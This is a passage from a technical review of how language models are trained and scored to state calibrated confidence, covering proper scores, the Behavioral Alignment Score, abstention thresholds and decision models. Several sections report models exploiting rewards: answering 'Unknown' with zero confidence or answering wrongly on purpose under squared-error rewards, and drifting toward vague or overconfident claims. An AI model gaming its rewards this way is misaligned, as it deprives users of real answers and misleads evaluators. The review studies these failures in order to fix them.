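2. Claude 2, a larger commercial model, merges the eight into one paragraph and adds confidence statements according to how often each claim appears.
3. Llama is fine-tuned on the merged paragraphs, so that it learns to write them directly.

This stage relies on agreement among samples, like the semantic confidence in the previous section, but applies it to each claim in a paragraph.

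The second stage is decision-based reinforcement learning, which used another 40,000 questions:

1. The model writes a paragraph in response to a query.
2. A surrogate reader receives the paragraph and the original quiz question, lists the answers that the paragraph suggests, and gives each a probability.
3. The reward is the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the model to raise the average reward, with a penalty for drifting far from the fine-tuned version.

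The surrogate reader consists of two networks that learned to imitate how Claude 2 reads paragraphs. Using Claude 2 itself, or people, would have made training far more expensive.

One test question asked what Hiram Percy Maxim invented for guns, and the right answer is the silencer. A version of Llama trained only for factual accuracy answered "the machine gun" and expressed no doubt. The calibrated model gave the Maxim gun 50%, the silencer 25% and the machine gun 25%. In training, its paragraph would score log 0.25, or about −1.4. The confident paragraph leaves no probability for the right answer. Training replaces zero with 0.0001, so that paragraph would score about −9.2.

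### Keeping the score proper

The surrogate reader judges each candidate answer separately, so its probabilities may not add up to 1. With the logarithmic score alone, the model could then gain by writing paragraphs that made every candidate look certain. Band and colleagues prevent this with an extra term:

reward = log(probability of the right answer) − λ × |1 − sum of all the probabilities|.

Suppose two answers are equally likely. If the reader gives each a probability of 0.5, the reward is log 0.5, or about −0.69. If the reader gives each a probability of 1, the first term rises to 0, but the probabilities add up to 2, so the penalty is λ. In general, multiplying probabilities that add up to 1 by a factor Z above 1 raises the first term by log Z and adds a penalty of λ(Z − 1). Because log Z is always less than Z − 1, the penalty is larger than the gain for any λ above 1. Probabilities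 that add up to less than 1 lower the first term and also incur the penalty. Band and colleagues prove that only the true probabilities maximize the expected reward when λ exceeds 1, and they used λ = 5.

This result applies only to the optimum. For trivia questions with one settled answer, a model would have to know every answer to reach it. A proper score does not even guarantee confidence calibration for a model that falls short of the optimum. Band and colleagues expected approximate calibration because training on such scores usually produces it in ordinary classifiers.

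### Results

The main comparison is with the version of Llama trained for factual accuracy, which learned from the same quiz questions but was rewarded for stating the right answer. Claude 2 simulated the reader in most tests, and people read a sample of the TriviaQA paragraphs. Jeopardy contains questions from the quiz show, SciQ contains science exam questions, and BioASQ contains biomedical questions written by experts. In the last test, the models wrote biographies of 500 people, a task neither had been trained on. Claude split each biography into separate claims, removed the subjective ones and checked the rest against Wikipedia.

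| Test | Factual model, accuracy | Factual model, ECE | Calibrated model, accuracy | Calibrated model, ECE | ECE of a constant 63% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, simulated reader | 63.3% | 0.367 | 64.7% | 0.108 | 0.00 |
| TriviaQA, human readers | 59.6% | 0.404 | 60.1% | 0.116 | 0.03 |
| Jeopardy | 64.1% | 0.359 | 65.7% | 0.088 | 0.01 |
| SciQ | 56.1% | 0.439 | 56.9% | 0.213 | 0.07 |
| BioASQ | 38.0% | 0.620 | 38.9% | 0.342 | 0.25 |
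| Biographies, by claim | 39.9% | 0.601 | 46.8% | 0.266 | 0.23 |

The calibrated model has a much lower ECE than the factual model in every test and is at least as accurate. But the factual model expresses no doubt, so the evaluation treats it as 100% confident, and its ECE equals its error rate. Much of the gap therefore comes from expressing any doubt at all. A fairer test of reinforcement learning, the second stage, compares the calibrated model with the first-stage model, which already expressed confidence. On TriviaQA, reinforcement learning reduced the ECE from 0.166 to 0.108 and raised accuracy from 61.0% to 64.7%.

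The last column is calculated rather than measured. It shows the ECE the factual model would have had if it had attached "I am 63% sure", its accuracy on TriviaQA, to everything it wrote. This constant would have given a lower ECE than the calibrated model's in every test, even on biomedical questions and biographies, but it would be useless for deciding which answers to check.

Band and colleagues recognised this weakness of ECE and added reliability diagrams, which plot the observed accuracy at each level of confidence. A constant confidence would appear as a single point. The calibrated model's points cover a wide range and, on TriviaQA, lie close to the diagonal where confidence equals accuracy, so its confidence helps to separate right answers from wrong ones. The diagrams don't give a number for comparing models on this. Squared error could have provided one, and unlike logarithmic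 loss, it stays finite when a reader gives the right answer no probability. The tables of results give only accuracy and ECE, and Band and colleagues also used ECE to choose among the best-rewarded versions of the model.

A less useful model can also have a lower ECE. When asked for plain paragraphs, GPT-4 had an ECE of 0.220 on TriviaQA, twice that of the calibrated Llama, but 78% of its answers were right. If the user from the worked example acted on every answer, their average loss would be 0.66, below the loss of 1 from checking everything.

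### Readers who set aside what they know

Band and colleagues told human and simulated readers to ignore their own knowledge, because they wanted to study people who depend heavily on the model. The guarantee therefore may not hold for a doctor who combines the note with a patient's history. The doctor's final forecast could be miscalibrated even if the forecast based on the note alone is calibrated.

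The human readers did less than the theory requires of a reader. They saw the question, the paragraph and the right answer, then reported how much confidence the paragraph expressed in its top answer and whether that answer was right. They had instructions to read the paragraph literally and did not have to choose an action. The experiment shows that people can extract calibrated probabilities from the text, but it did not test whether they make better decisions with it.

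The selection of readers also favoured agreement with the simulation. Of 117 crowdworkers, 32 passed a first test, and a second test narrowed these to the best 15, who did the main task. Band and colleagues later removed five whose answers agreed poorly with Claude's. Even then, the correlation between people's reported confidence and Claude's was only 0.63 for the calibrated model, compared with 0.89 between pairs of people on a small shared sample.

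In *Reliable Decision-Making via Calibration-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024), Jang, Cho and colleagues adapt the idea to models that look up documents before writing. They object that the original method requires fine-tuning three language models, uses a reinforcement learning algorithm known to be unstable, and doesn't carry over directly to retrieved documents. In their tests, adding a document made answers more accurate but more overconfident.

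Their method leaves the writing model unchanged. A simulated user reads text based on a document and answers the question ten times, and a separate predictor learns from the share of correct answers. For a new question, the predictor estimates how likely the user is to answer correctly with each of 20 documents, before the model writes anything. The model then uses the document with the highest probability, and the user receives that probability as a separate number. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, 42% of the user's answers were correct and the ECE was 0.106. The squared error was 0.206, compared with 0.244 for a constant forecast equal to the accuracy, so the probabilities did carry information about individual questions.

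### True but less precise claims

After the first stage of training, the calibrated model was less accurate than the factual model on TriviaQA, but 44.5% of the claims in its biographies were true, compared with 39.9% for the factual model. Band and colleagues attribute this to the calibrated model making a higher proportion of less precise claims, which still count as correct. In a biography of the racing car designer Rory Byrne, for example, the factual model gave a series of dates and jobs, several of them wrong. The fully trained calibrated model hedged its specific claims and ended by saying that his designs had helped teams to succeed.

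Vagueness affects scores differently on the two kinds of test. A quiz question requires a particular name, and the evaluation scored a paragraph that suggested no answer as if it had given a wrong one with 100% confidence. The biography test had no preset questions and checked only the claims the model made, so a model could raise its score by replacing a doubtful date with a vaguer, safer claim.

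Suppose a model knows that someone was born in the 1940s and gives 1943 a 50% chance, with the rest spread evenly over the other nine years. One text gives only the decade, and another adds the 50% for 1943. If the question is which decade the person was born in, readers of both texts answer with certainty and get the same reward. If the question is which year, a reader of the first text can only give each year 10%, for an expected logarithmic score of −2.30, compared with −1.79 for a reader of the second.

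Both readers are calibrated over many people whose most likely birth years are spread evenly across the decade. The reader of the vaguer text is like someone with a base-rate predictor, and only the question about the year reveals what the text left out. Whoever designs the questions therefore decides how precise a model has to be. The training used one question for each paragraph, so it did not directly reward precision in sentences the question did not cover. Band and colleagues suggest that a more representative set of questions would help the method work for real decisions.

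*Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) deliberately makes claims vaguer so that they are more likely to be true. The method samples 100 answers to a question, groups similar answers into larger and larger sets, and rewrites the claim to cover a whole set. It uses a separate sample with known answers to determine how large the sets must be to reach a chosen accuracy, with a statistical guarantee. The user can then choose between precise claims and safe ones. But the scoring does not penalise generality, so accuracy alone cannot show whether a claim is still worth reading. For example, the model reduced a full birth date in a biography to the year alone at one confidence level, and at a higher level it wrote that the person was born on a day that is not a common birthdate.

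### Scoring every claim in a long answer

A single question cannot test all the confidence statements in a long text, and calibration may change from the start of the text to the end. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026), the ECE of unadjusted token probabilities rose from about 0.2 near the start of an answer to above 0.5 near the end. Post-processing with bins kept the ECE much lower for most of the answer.

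In *LoVeC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) train models to put a confidence score from 0 to 10 after each sentence, again with a logarithmic reward. Software can read these scores more easily than phrases such as "I believe", and can filter out doubtful sentences without rewriting the others. If the reward were for confidence alone, a model could easily earn it by writing obvious statements and marking them 10, so the training also rewards informativeness.

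In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) found that when they rewarded true claims and calibrated confidence together, the model drifted towards high confidence in everything. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) also reports that models exploited such combined rewards on practical datasets.

Liu and Wang train for the two goals separately. They first train the model on pairs of answers that make the same claims with different confidence, so that only the confidence can explain which one is better. They then reward true claims without adjusting the parts of the output that state confidence. Each claim scores 1 if it is true and 0 if not, minus a fixed penalty of 0.6. A claim with probability p of being true therefore adds p − 0.6 to the reward on average, which is a gain only if p is above 0.6.

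A safe generality still earns 0.4, as much as a precise fact the model is sure of. Liu and Wang therefore also require claims to be relevant to the query, so that the model can't collect rewards for unrelated true statements. On biographies, the share of true claims rose from 45.7% to 65.9%, but the ECE also rose, from 0.124 to 0.189. They separately checked answers against a reference list of facts and found coverage close to the original model's. Such a list works like a set of questions chosen in advance, because an answer loses credit for leaving out a listed fact.

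In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) have a model label each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable, then drop or soften the unreliable parts in its answer. Their score combines the share of claims that are true with the number of true claims, up to an expected total. Their method raised the score of one 8-billion-parameter model from 65.6 to 70.6 out of 100, while methods that trained the model to abstain reduced it to 30.2. The score penalises a model for saying too little, but it doesn't measure how much the reader learns from each true claim.

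### How readers understand a hedge

Most of the confidence statements in Band and colleagues' work were percentages, which leave little room for interpretation. For the phrases in the biographies, Claude used a list based on a 1990 study of how people understand them, in which "likely" means 75% and "doubtful" means 10%. Because readers interpret such phrases differently, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, describe the confidence a sentence conveys as a distribution over the probabilities that different readers would take from it. The distribution's average shows how confident the sentence sounds, and its concentration shows how closely readers agree.

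Their method adjusts the wording after the model has answered:

1. Estimate the model's confidence, for example from the agreement among 20 sampled answers.
2. Correct the average with a curve fitted to questions whose answers are known, and leave the concentration unchanged.
3. Search a collection of hedging phrases for those that readers understand in the closest way.
4. Have a language model rewrite the answer with the help of these phrases.

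This correction reduced a version of ECE by between 45% and 59% across three sets of questions when the original confidence came from agreement among samples. It also did better than telling the model to hedge. But like any post-processing, it cannot add information that the original confidence lacked.

Yeh and colleagues also introduce a measure called faithfulness divergence, meant to capture how surprised readers are when they learn the truth. It multiplies the concentration by the change in belief that one observation of the truth would cause. The formula can reward hedging. Suppose that 90% of a set of answers are right and the readers' concentration is 10. Wording that conveys 90% on average has an expected divergence of about 0.42, while wording that conveys 75% has about 0.28. A lower divergence therefore doesn't always mean more honest wording, although the fall in ECE doesn't depend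 on this measure.

Individual readers may also be misled when the average reading is calibrated. Suppose that half of readers take "probably" to mean 55%, the other half take it to mean 85%, and 70% of the answers described this way are right, which matches the average reading. With the losses from the worked example, the first group checks every answer and loses 1 per answer, when acting would have lost 0.9 on average. The second group acts, expecting to lose 0.45 on average, and loses 0.9. Yeh and colleagues estimated how readers differ by using three language models in place of people, after comparing the models' judgements with an existing set of human ratings.

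## Scoring a model's stated confidence by the choice to answer or abstain

When a model states its confidence as a number, users have less to interpret than when it writes "probably". They can accept an answer when the number is above their own threshold and abstain otherwise, which may mean checking the answer or looking elsewhere. Confidence calibration protects these users, but it does not measure how much they benefit from the model's stated confidence. *BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of this, the Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS), which is the average benefit to users with many different thresholds who rely on the stated confidence.

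### From one user to a score

A user with threshold t gains 1 by accepting a right answer, loses t/(1 − t) by accepting a wrong one, and gets 0 by abstaining. If an answer is right with probability p, accepting it is worth on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is above t. The user from the worked example has a threshold of 2/3. Compared with checking, acting on a right answer saves this user 1 and acting on a wrong one costs 2, which is t/(1 − t).

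The user doesn't know p, so they accept when the stated confidence s is at least t. BAS assumes that users' thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A share s of them accept the answer, and each gains 1 if it is right. If it is wrong, adding up their losses gives −s − ln(1 − s). The score for one answer is therefore

s if the answer is right, and s + ln(1 − s) if it is wrong.

A model's BAS is the average score over all its answers. The best possible BAS is 1, and it has no lower limit. A model with zero confidence in every answer scores 0.

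Honesty maximises the expected score. If the model raises its stated confidence slightly above s, only users with a threshold of about s switch to accepting. Their average gain is (p − s)/(1 − s), which is positive when s is below p and negative when s is above it. The expected score therefore rises until s = p and falls afterwards. Wu and colleagues reach the same result by differentiating the expected score, s + (1 − p) × ln(1 − s).

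BAS also rewards information. In the worked example, the base-rate predictor scores 0.233 and the true predictor 0.360, although both are calibrated.

### The penalty for overconfidence

The table shows how much a model's expected score worsens if it states a confidence of 0.9 or 0.1, instead of 0.5, for an answer that has an even chance of being right.

| Score | Cost of stating 0.9 | Cost of stating 0.1 |
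|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| BAS | 0.40 | 0.11 |

Squared error and the logarithmic score penalize overconfidence and underconfidence equally. BAS penalizes overconfidence almost four times as much, because it leads users to accept wrong answers, while underconfidence only makes them miss right ones. A right answer never lowers the score below zero, however low the model's confidence was.

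Wu and colleagues illustrate the difference with two answers, one right and one wrong. A model that gives both answers a confidence of 0.999 has the same logarithmic score and squared error as a model that gives both 0.001. But the first model's BAS is −2.45, while the second's is almost exactly zero because nearly all its users abstain.

Like the logarithmic score, BAS gives an infinite penalty for a wrong answer stated with complete certainty. Wu and colleagues therefore cap confidence at 0.9999, which limits the penalty for one answer to about 8.2. The score depends heavily on this cap for models that often state 100% confidence.

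### Whose decisions count

The even spread of thresholds is an assumption. Wu and colleagues also allow any other spread, described by a weight w(t), and reporting confidence honestly remains optimal as long as every threshold has some weight. But the choice of spread can change which of two imperfect predictors scores better.

A lenient group of users has weight 2(1 − t), so low thresholds are more common. For a stated confidence s, a right answer then scores 2s − s² and a wrong one scores −s². The base-rate predictor always states 0.6, so it scores 0.84 when right and −0.36 when wrong, which averages 0.6 × 0.84 − 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.360. With evenly spread thresholds, it scores 0.6 when right and −0.316 when wrong, which averages 0.233. The table also includes the other predictors and a strict group with weight 2t.

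| Predictor | Lenient users | Even spread (BAS) | Strict users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-rate | 0.360 | 0.233 | 0.107 |
| True | 0.450 | 0.360 | 0.270 |
| Overconfident | 0.366 | 0.193 | 0.021 |

The overconfident predictor is slightly better than the base rate for the lenient group and clearly worse for the others.

The lenient score is accuracy minus squared error. This is consistent with the earlier result that squared error weights all thresholds equally, because that result measures users' stakes differently. It assumes that a user with threshold t gains 1 − t from a right answer and loses t from a wrong one, so the two always add up to 1. Under BAS, every user gains 1 from a right answer, so the total grows with the threshold. For a wrong answer stated at 0.99, about 61% of the BAS penalty comes from users with thresholds above 0.9, who are a tenth of all users.

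The choice of spread may matter less when models differ greatly. Wu and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1, Grok-3 and GPT-4o under an even spread and two stricter ones. The three models kept the same order on every test, though the gaps between them widened. On competition mathematics, GPT-4o's score fell from −5.06 to −13.61 under the strictest spread.

### What twelve models scored

Wu and colleagues tested twelve models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, by asking each for an answer and its confidence in the same reply. The questions came from SimpleQA (short factual questions), MedQA (a multiple-choice medical exam) and AIME (a mathematics competition).

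Every model had a positive BAS on MedQA, from 0.39 to 0.76, and a negative one on SimpleQA, from −0.48 to −3.86. A negative score means that users would have done better on average by ignoring the model. On AIME, scores ranged from −6.52 for Phi-4 to 0.57 for gpt-oss. More accurate models tended to score higher, but GPT-4o got 11.7% of its AIME answers right and scored far below Mistral Small, which got 5.0% right. A wrong answer given with 99% confidence scores about −3.6, so GPT-4o must have given many wrong answers with even higher confidence to average −5.06 on AIME.

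Two models with nearly the same ECE can differ greatly in BAS:

| Test | Model | Accuracy | ECE | BAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Llama 3.3 | 19.4% | 0.681 | −2.97 |
| SimpleQA | Mistral Medium | 20.2% | 0.688 | −1.26 |
| AIME | Llama 3.3 | 8.3% | 0.528 | −3.81 |
| AIME | Mistral Medium | 30.0% | 0.548 | −1.42 |

The SimpleQA pair is the clearer case, because the models are also about equally accurate and about equally good at ranking their answers by confidence. Llama gave more of its wrong answers a confidence close to 100%. ECE barely changes when the confidence in a wrong answer rises from 95% to 99.9%, but a user with a threshold of 99% would accept the answer only at the higher confidence. On AIME, part of the gap comes from Mistral's higher accuracy.

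The logarithmic score would have led to much the same conclusions. Wu and colleagues found that it correlated closely with BAS across models and tests, because the models were overconfident far more often than underconfident.

Two simple changes helped on SimpleQA. One was top-k elicitation, in which the model lists several candidate answers (here three) with probabilities, and the user takes the most probable one. The other was recalibration by isotonic regression on 1,000 separate questions. The last column of the table gives the calculated score each model would get if its confidence on every question equalled its overall accuracy.

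| Model | Direct question | Top three | Recalibrated | Constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −3.86 | −0.42 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −0.66 | −0.22 | 0.000 | 0.008 |
| Grok-3 Mini | −0.86 | −0.50 | 0.026 | 0.021 |
| Llama 3.3 | −2.97 | −0.25 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| Phi-4 | −3.63 | −0.61 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

Having the model list three candidates left accuracy largely unchanged and needed no extra queries, but every score stayed negative. Asking it to reflect on those candidates in a second step made the scores worse again.

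Recalibration removed nearly all the harm, and for gpt-oss, 50 questions were enough to do this. But none of the recalibrated models clearly did better than stating the same confidence for every answer. Users no longer accepted bad answers, mostly because they accepted almost no answers at all. If Llama's confidence had separated right from wrong answers perfectly, its BAS would have been 0.194.

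### Stating the penalty in the question

BAS leaves the decision to answer or abstain to the user. Kalai and colleagues instead proposed in 2025 that test questions should state the penalty for a wrong answer and let the model decide. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never lowers the score. With a stated confidence target of 0.75, a wrong answer would lose 3 points, and the model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure.

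Stating the target also makes the comparison between models fairer. If the penalty is hidden, a model that abstains often does better under some penalties, and one that rarely abstains does better under others. If it is stated, the best policy for any target is to answer when the probability of being right exceeds the target and abstain otherwise. Kalai and colleagues want established tests to adopt such targets, because adding a few separate tests of honesty would leave the incentive to guess in the existing ones. They consider it impractical to base the penalty on real harms, which differ between applications and groups of users.

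Models do not reliably follow such instructions. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models kept answering as the stated penalty rose, so their average scores on hard questions became sharply negative. Telling them to use their confidence to avoid the penalty changed almost nothing.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested twelve versions of four small open models. At a threshold of 0.75, adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the models abstained slightly less at the higher threshold. A high abstention rate therefore doesn't show that a model is applying the threshold.

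Moon also applied the threshold outside the model. After the model answered, Moon asked it whether the answer was correct, recalibrated the probability it gave to "yes", and accepted the answer if the recalibrated probability exceeded the target. This policy answered 46% of questions at a target of 0.5 and 4% at 0.9. At 0.5 it clearly beat the models' own decisions. But at a target of 0.75, it did worse than always abstaining when Moon calibrated it on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another with more obscure subjects.

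Earlier attempts to train one model for all targets also failed, and *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) trained a separate model for each penalty. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to how GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, normalizes rewards. GRPO samples several answers to a question, subtracts their average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose half of the answers are right. With a target of 0.5, right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong answers get −1. With a target of 0.9, they get 1 and −9. After both steps, each pair becomes 1 and −1, so the model can't learn that a wrong answer is worse when the target is 0.9.

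He and colleagues leave out the division. To stop the largest penalties from dominating training, they multiply all rewards at target p by (1 − p)^b and gradually raise b from 0 to 1. This factor does not affect whether answering is better than abstaining. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions on which their 4-billion-parameter model abstained rose from about 19% to about 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%.

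With abstention switched off, the model answered 57.4% of questions correctly, slightly below the 58.2% after ordinary training. On SimpleQA, however, fewer than 5% of its answers were right in this setting, and when it could abstain, it still answered often enough to miss the requested accuracy by 38 points on average.

### Rewarding stated confidence

A developer can also use a score such as BAS as the reward in training. The reward then affects the model's answers as well as its confidence. Under squared error alone, the model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which it could not do if the answer were fixed.

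*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* tested how often models exploit this. The researchers trained Qwen 2.5, a 3-billion-parameter model, on mathematics and on HotpotQA questions with some of the source texts removed. The table gives accuracy after training with different rewards.

| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
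|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| Squared error only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Correctness minus squared error | 63.2% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| BAS formula | 61.1% | 19.2% | 33.1% |

When the reward depended only on squared error, accuracy fell to almost zero. Models exploiting such rewards sometimes wrote "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Adding a bonus for correct answers helps only if the bonus is large enough relative to the penalty. If a correct answer adds one point and the reward subtracts twice the squared error, a model that honestly reports its probability p of being right has an expected score of p × (2p − 1). This is negative when p is below one half, so the model scores higher by deliberately answering wrong with a confidence of 0, which scores 0. Accuracy fell most on the hard questions.

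The paper proves that any reward built by averaging over thresholds, as BAS is, avoids this incentive. If the model reports its true confidence, its expected reward never falls as its chance of being right rises. Correctness minus squared error also has this property, since it is the score for the lenient users above. Both rewards produced well-calibrated models on BigMath, another mathematics set, and each lowered accuracy there by at most about one point. On DeepMath, though, the BAS formula lowered accuracy on easy questions by 20 points, so training may not reach the optimum even when the reward makes honest effort optimal.

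### Why ordinary training leaves models overconfident

Many systems take a model's confidence from the probability of its final decision token, such as "Safe" or "Unsafe". *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of training three small Qwen3 models on common-sense questions and content moderation. Supervised fine-tuning trained the models directly on the correct labels, while reinforcement learning let them reason first and rewarded only correct decisions.

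On common-sense questions, the smallest model had 68.6% accuracy and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.074 with supervised training, compared with 73.7% accuracy and an ECE of 0.244 with reinforcement learning. The model trained with reinforcement learning gave nearly every decision a probability close to 1, so its confidence was almost as uninformative as a constant.

Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each question from the untrained models and found that at least 94% of decision tokens had a probability above 0.99, so reinforcement learning had almost no cautious examples to reward. When they replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning that led to another answer, the decision changed in at least 92% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. So the token's probability reflects what the reasoning concluded, not whether the reasoning is sound.

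Their remedy trains the decision token separately. It pushes the token's probability towards 1 after a correct decision and makes the probabilities of all the options more equal after a wrong one. On common-sense questions, the smallest model's ECE fell to 0.160 with no loss of accuracy, while the middle-sized model's accuracy fell by 2.7 points.

This objective is not a proper score. With two options, a decision that is right with probability p has an average target of p + (1 − p)/2, so the ideal confidence under this objective for a decision that is right 60% of the time would be 80%. At an accuracy of 88%, the ideal confidence exceeds the accuracy by an average of 6 percentage points, which could account for much of the ECE of 0.07 to 0.09 that remained on content moderation.

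### Acting on one's own probabilities

An accurate probability is of little use if the model ignores it when choosing an action. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, tested whether models do this, using 200 cases from 20 datasets in fields such as medicine and finance. In one case, a model estimates the probability that a student will drop out. It then learns that unnecessary support costs 100 and failing to provide needed support costs 1,000, so it should offer support if the probability is above 0.091.

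Without special training, six small models contradicted their own stated probabilities in a quarter to a half of their decisions when they answered directly. Their probabilities also shifted by 0.16 to 0.24, beyond what random sampling would explain, when the costs were introduced, even though the evidence stayed the same.

Yamin and colleagues fine-tuned the models to repeat their original probability and choose the action it implied, which reduced the shift to between 0.02 and 0.12. When the models also wrote out the calculation, the three most capable got fewer than 2% of decisions wrong on familiar kinds of problem. Unfamiliar descriptions of the costs remained harder for the models, which still contradicted their stated probability in 16% to 43% of these cases when they answered directly.

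The models also learned to detect missing costs. In a second test, the researchers replaced at least one cost with an irrelevant sentence in half of the cases. Untrained models that answered directly correctly identified which costs were missing, or that none were, in 11% to 43% of cases. Trained models did so in 85% to 99.7%. The best system used one model to detect missing costs and another to make the decision when none were missing.

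None of this training used the real outcomes. A model that gives every student the same probability can pass as coherent if it keeps to that number and acts on it. The tests therefore do not show whether the probabilities became more or less accurate or informative.

### Confidence in single claims

A long answer may contain both right and wrong statements, so a single confidence score does little to help a user decide which parts to check. In *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, Abbasli, Wang and colleagues (2026) split each answer into claims of at most 15 words. They estimate confidence in each claim by having a model verify it and by counting how often it recurs in other sampled answers. They then recalibrate these estimates on questions with known answers.

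For GPT-4o on TriviaQA, this improved calibration, with an ECE of 0.006 compared with 0.096 for a recalibrated confidence in the whole response. But the squared error rose from 0.165 to 0.208, and the confidence became worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones, so it gave users less of the information they need to choose between answers.

On TruthfulQA's questions about misconceptions, GPT-4o had an ECE of 0.412. The model confirmed its own mistakes and so gave them high confidence. A method in which one model cross-examines another had an ECE of 0.112. Abbasli and colleagues conclude that such questions need outside evidence or active questioning as well as a confidence estimate.

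### Easier and vaguer answers

Proper scores reward a model for stating its honest confidence in the answer it gives, but they do not determine which answer it should give. Suppose again that a model knows someone was born in the 1940s and gives 1943 a 50% chance. If the grader accepts either a decade or a year, "the 1940s" earns a BAS of almost 1, while "1943" with an honest confidence of 0.5 earns 0.15 on average. Accuracy minus squared error gives 1 and 0.25. Under both scores, an honest model expects to earn more from an answer that is more likely to be right, which stops it from failing on purpose but also steers it towards whichever answer the grader is most likely to accept.

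Adding an obvious statement to the claim about 1943 also raises the average BAS, from 0.15 to 0.58. A model that can choose its own questions or tasks could likewise raise its score by choosing easy ones.

This happens because the utility behind BAS gives every right answer a value of 1, however vague. For open-ended answers, the score would also have to reflect how useful each answer is to the user. This isn't necessary if the user fixes the possible answers in advance, as with products that return probabilities over a set of options.

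## Decision models that return probabilities over fixed options

Since September 2026, companies have offered models for software that has to choose from a list, for example which department should handle a message. A developer supplies the case, a question and the possible answers, and the model returns a probability for each answer. Like the user in the worked example, the software can act when the highest probability is above a threshold and otherwise check, by passing the case to a stronger model or a person.

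### How the interface works

Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, call these systems typed decision models because each question has a specified answer type: one of several options, yes or no, or a level on a scale. The first was Jev, from the company TypeSafe. A typed decision model scores every option and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

An ordinary language model spreads its probability over all possible text. If it gives "billing" 0.3 and "technical support" 0.1, the remaining 0.6 goes to other wordings and replies. A decision model returns probabilities for the listed options only, in one pass and without generating text.

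Developers can get nearly the same result from an ordinary model by labelling the options A, B, C and so on, and comparing only the probabilities the model gives those letters as its next token. Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Releasing the Inner Jev*, did this with Gemma 4 31B, an open model. On their own set of 2,352 questions, Gemma scored 79.6 out of 100 on a measure that combines accuracy and calibration, compared with 80.1 for Jev.

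Because the probabilities add up to 1, they make sense only if exactly one option is right. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) describes a question that needs two passages to answer. Three decision models each gave one passage a probability above 0.90 and the other a probability below 0.10. Someone who needs every relevant passage should ask a separate yes-or-no question about each passage.

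Developers also have to be careful about which number they use. Besides the probabilities, Jev returns a "confidence" that is zero when all the options are equally likely. With two options, a confidence of 2/3 corresponds to a probability of 0.83. If the user in the worked example applied their probability threshold of 2/3 to the confidence instead, they would check some answers that were worth acting on.

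### What developers disclose about training

TypeSafe calls its training method Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions, but has not published Jev's reward, data, size or architecture. Laya, which has public weights and fewer than half a billion parameters, is better documented. According to Brom and Weigang, its code combines supervised training with rewards based on strictly proper scores. Other open models use only the logarithmic score. Geuter and colleagues trained Gemma this way on about 260,000 decisions, which raised its result from 79.6 to 89.0.

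*StartLux-Decision* (Zhuang, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes models that answer directly when their top probability is at least 0.9 and otherwise reason first. The reward for reasoning is the improvement in a proper score, minus a penalty for excessive length. Like BAS, the score averages the benefit to users with different thresholds, but it gives extra weight to thresholds around 0.8 and 0.9.

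The reward had only a small effect on calibration. The calibration error of the 4-billion-parameter model fell from 9.0 to 8.1 percentage points, and a simple correction afterwards brought both versions to about 3. The larger effect was that the two smaller models hit the length limit while reasoning much less often, mainly because of the length penalty.

### Calibration before and after temperature scaling

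The simple correction is temperature scaling, which raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature T above 1 reduces confidence without changing which option has the highest probability. Developers choose T using questions with known answers.

In *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, Rafe and Das (2026) sent the same questions to eight decision models from six families and to several ordinary language models. In one test, CLINC-150, the models choose which of 150 intents a request expresses. The last column of the table shows the largest share of answers a user could have accepted with at most 5% of them wrong, if the user had chosen the acceptance threshold in hindsight.

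| Model | Accuracy | ECE as shipped | ECE after scaling | Accepted at 5% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 91.3% | 0.032 | 0.032 | 93% |
| Nimble-9B | 86.0% | 0.069 | 0.037 | 66% |
| Kev-9B | 85.0% | 0.377 | 0.046 | 61% |
| Laya (multilingual) | 0.5% | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0% |

Kev-9B does badly as shipped because its developer fitted a temperature of 2.3 on questions with few options. With two options, that temperature lowers a probability of 0.9 to 0.72. With 150 options and the remaining probability spread evenly, it lowers 0.9 to 0.13, because it raises each of the 149 small probabilities. Without the stored temperature, the model's ECE was 0.051.

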